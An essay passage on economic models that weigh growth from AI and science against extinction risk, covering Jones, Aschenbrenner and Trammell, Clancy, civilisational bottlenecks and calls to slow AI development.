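Economists have asked how much risk a society should accept in return for getting richer. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In one of his models, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year, and a planner chooses how long to use it. If people value income logarithmically, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With growth of g a year, a yearly risk of δ, and a year of life worth v times a year's consumption, the best time to run AI is

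1/δ − v/g

years. With 10 per cent growth, a 1 per cent yearly risk and a v of 6, that is 40 years. Incomes would rise about fiftyfold, and there would be a one in three chance of catastrophe along the way. The Digital Speaker, in *AI*, gives the same growth, risk and final odds in its summary of Jones's work.

The answer changes a lot if extra income loses its value faster. If an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the same inputs give about four and a half years and a total risk of just over 4 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports that if the value of extra consumption falls faster than in the logarithmic case, people should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

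According to Bostrom's summary, the risk worth taking in Jones's model rises greatly if AI can also reduce mortality. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but may gain a lot from another century of life, which is why Bostrom's own models tolerate such high risks.

In Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden's extension allows waiting to improve safety and includes growth from sources other than AI. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, and in the new version some pause is best for certain settings.

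Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower progress is not necessarily safer, because if existing technology is already dangerous, stopping at the current level prolongs the danger. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.2 per cent risk each year. If the stage lasts fifty years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. Moving twice as fast cuts the stage to twenty-five years and the total risk to about 5 per cent. They also argue that people become willing to sacrifice more for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose.

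Faster development is not always safer. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged unless the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the speed. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, humanity faces four times the yearly risk for half as long, so the total risk doubles. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. This conclusion supports technological progress in general, but not necessarily a race to build AI, because most of the risk from superintelligence may come from the transition itself.

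A commenter on an earlier version, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, doubted that wealth would make people safer, since even rich countries may spend money on dangerous weapons if they fear being conquered. The argument from wealth is therefore weakest for technologies that give one country an advantage over another, which probably include advanced AI.

Bottlenecks complicate the argument for getting through a dangerous stage quickly. If a disaster near the end of that stage left survivors who rebuilt, their descendants would have to go through the whole stage again. This added risk should be counted in d, and it could make a late bottleneck worse than it would seem from the survivors' chances of rebuilding alone.

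Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether a philanthropist should speed up science if it might also help people engineer deadly viruses. He estimates that a dollar spent on science normally does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilisation itself were not in danger, the benefits of science would outweigh the harm as long as new biological threats raised yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament are well below that.

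The possibility of extinction makes the decision much harder. Clancy calculates that the tournament's experts put the yearly risk of extinction from these threats about 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the experts are right, then in one version of his model, anyone who values the long-run future at more than about 100 years of present welfare should prefer not to speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who values the future far more than that should want to hold science back. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

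The survivors' prospects could matter here because a pandemic seems much more likely to leave a few people alive than to kill everyone. Suppose an engineered pandemic is ten times as likely to cause a bottleneck as to cause extinction. Counting bottlenecks then multiplies the long-run danger by 1.6 on the hopeful view and 5.6 on the gloomy one, which lowers Clancy's threshold from 100 years to about 63 or 18 years. Someone who values the future at, say, 50 years of present welfare could favor or oppose faster science depending on their beliefs about x, s and d.

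### Calls to slow down AI

People can call for slower AI development without relying on this reasoning about survivors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI because they think it would kill everyone, in which case x, s and d do not matter. Someone worried about permanent loss of control can also ignore bottlenecks, since billions of people might live through it. A substantial risk of extinction or loss of control would also be reason enough to support the calls to pace AI development made in 2026, including an open letter in July and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

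Bottlenecks matter more when people decide *how* to slow AI down. Bostrom warns that an international agreement to pause AI could lead to conflict if countries accused one another of cheating. A nuclear war would be much more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone, so the long-run harm from risking one to enforce a pause depends largely on whether the survivors could rebuild.
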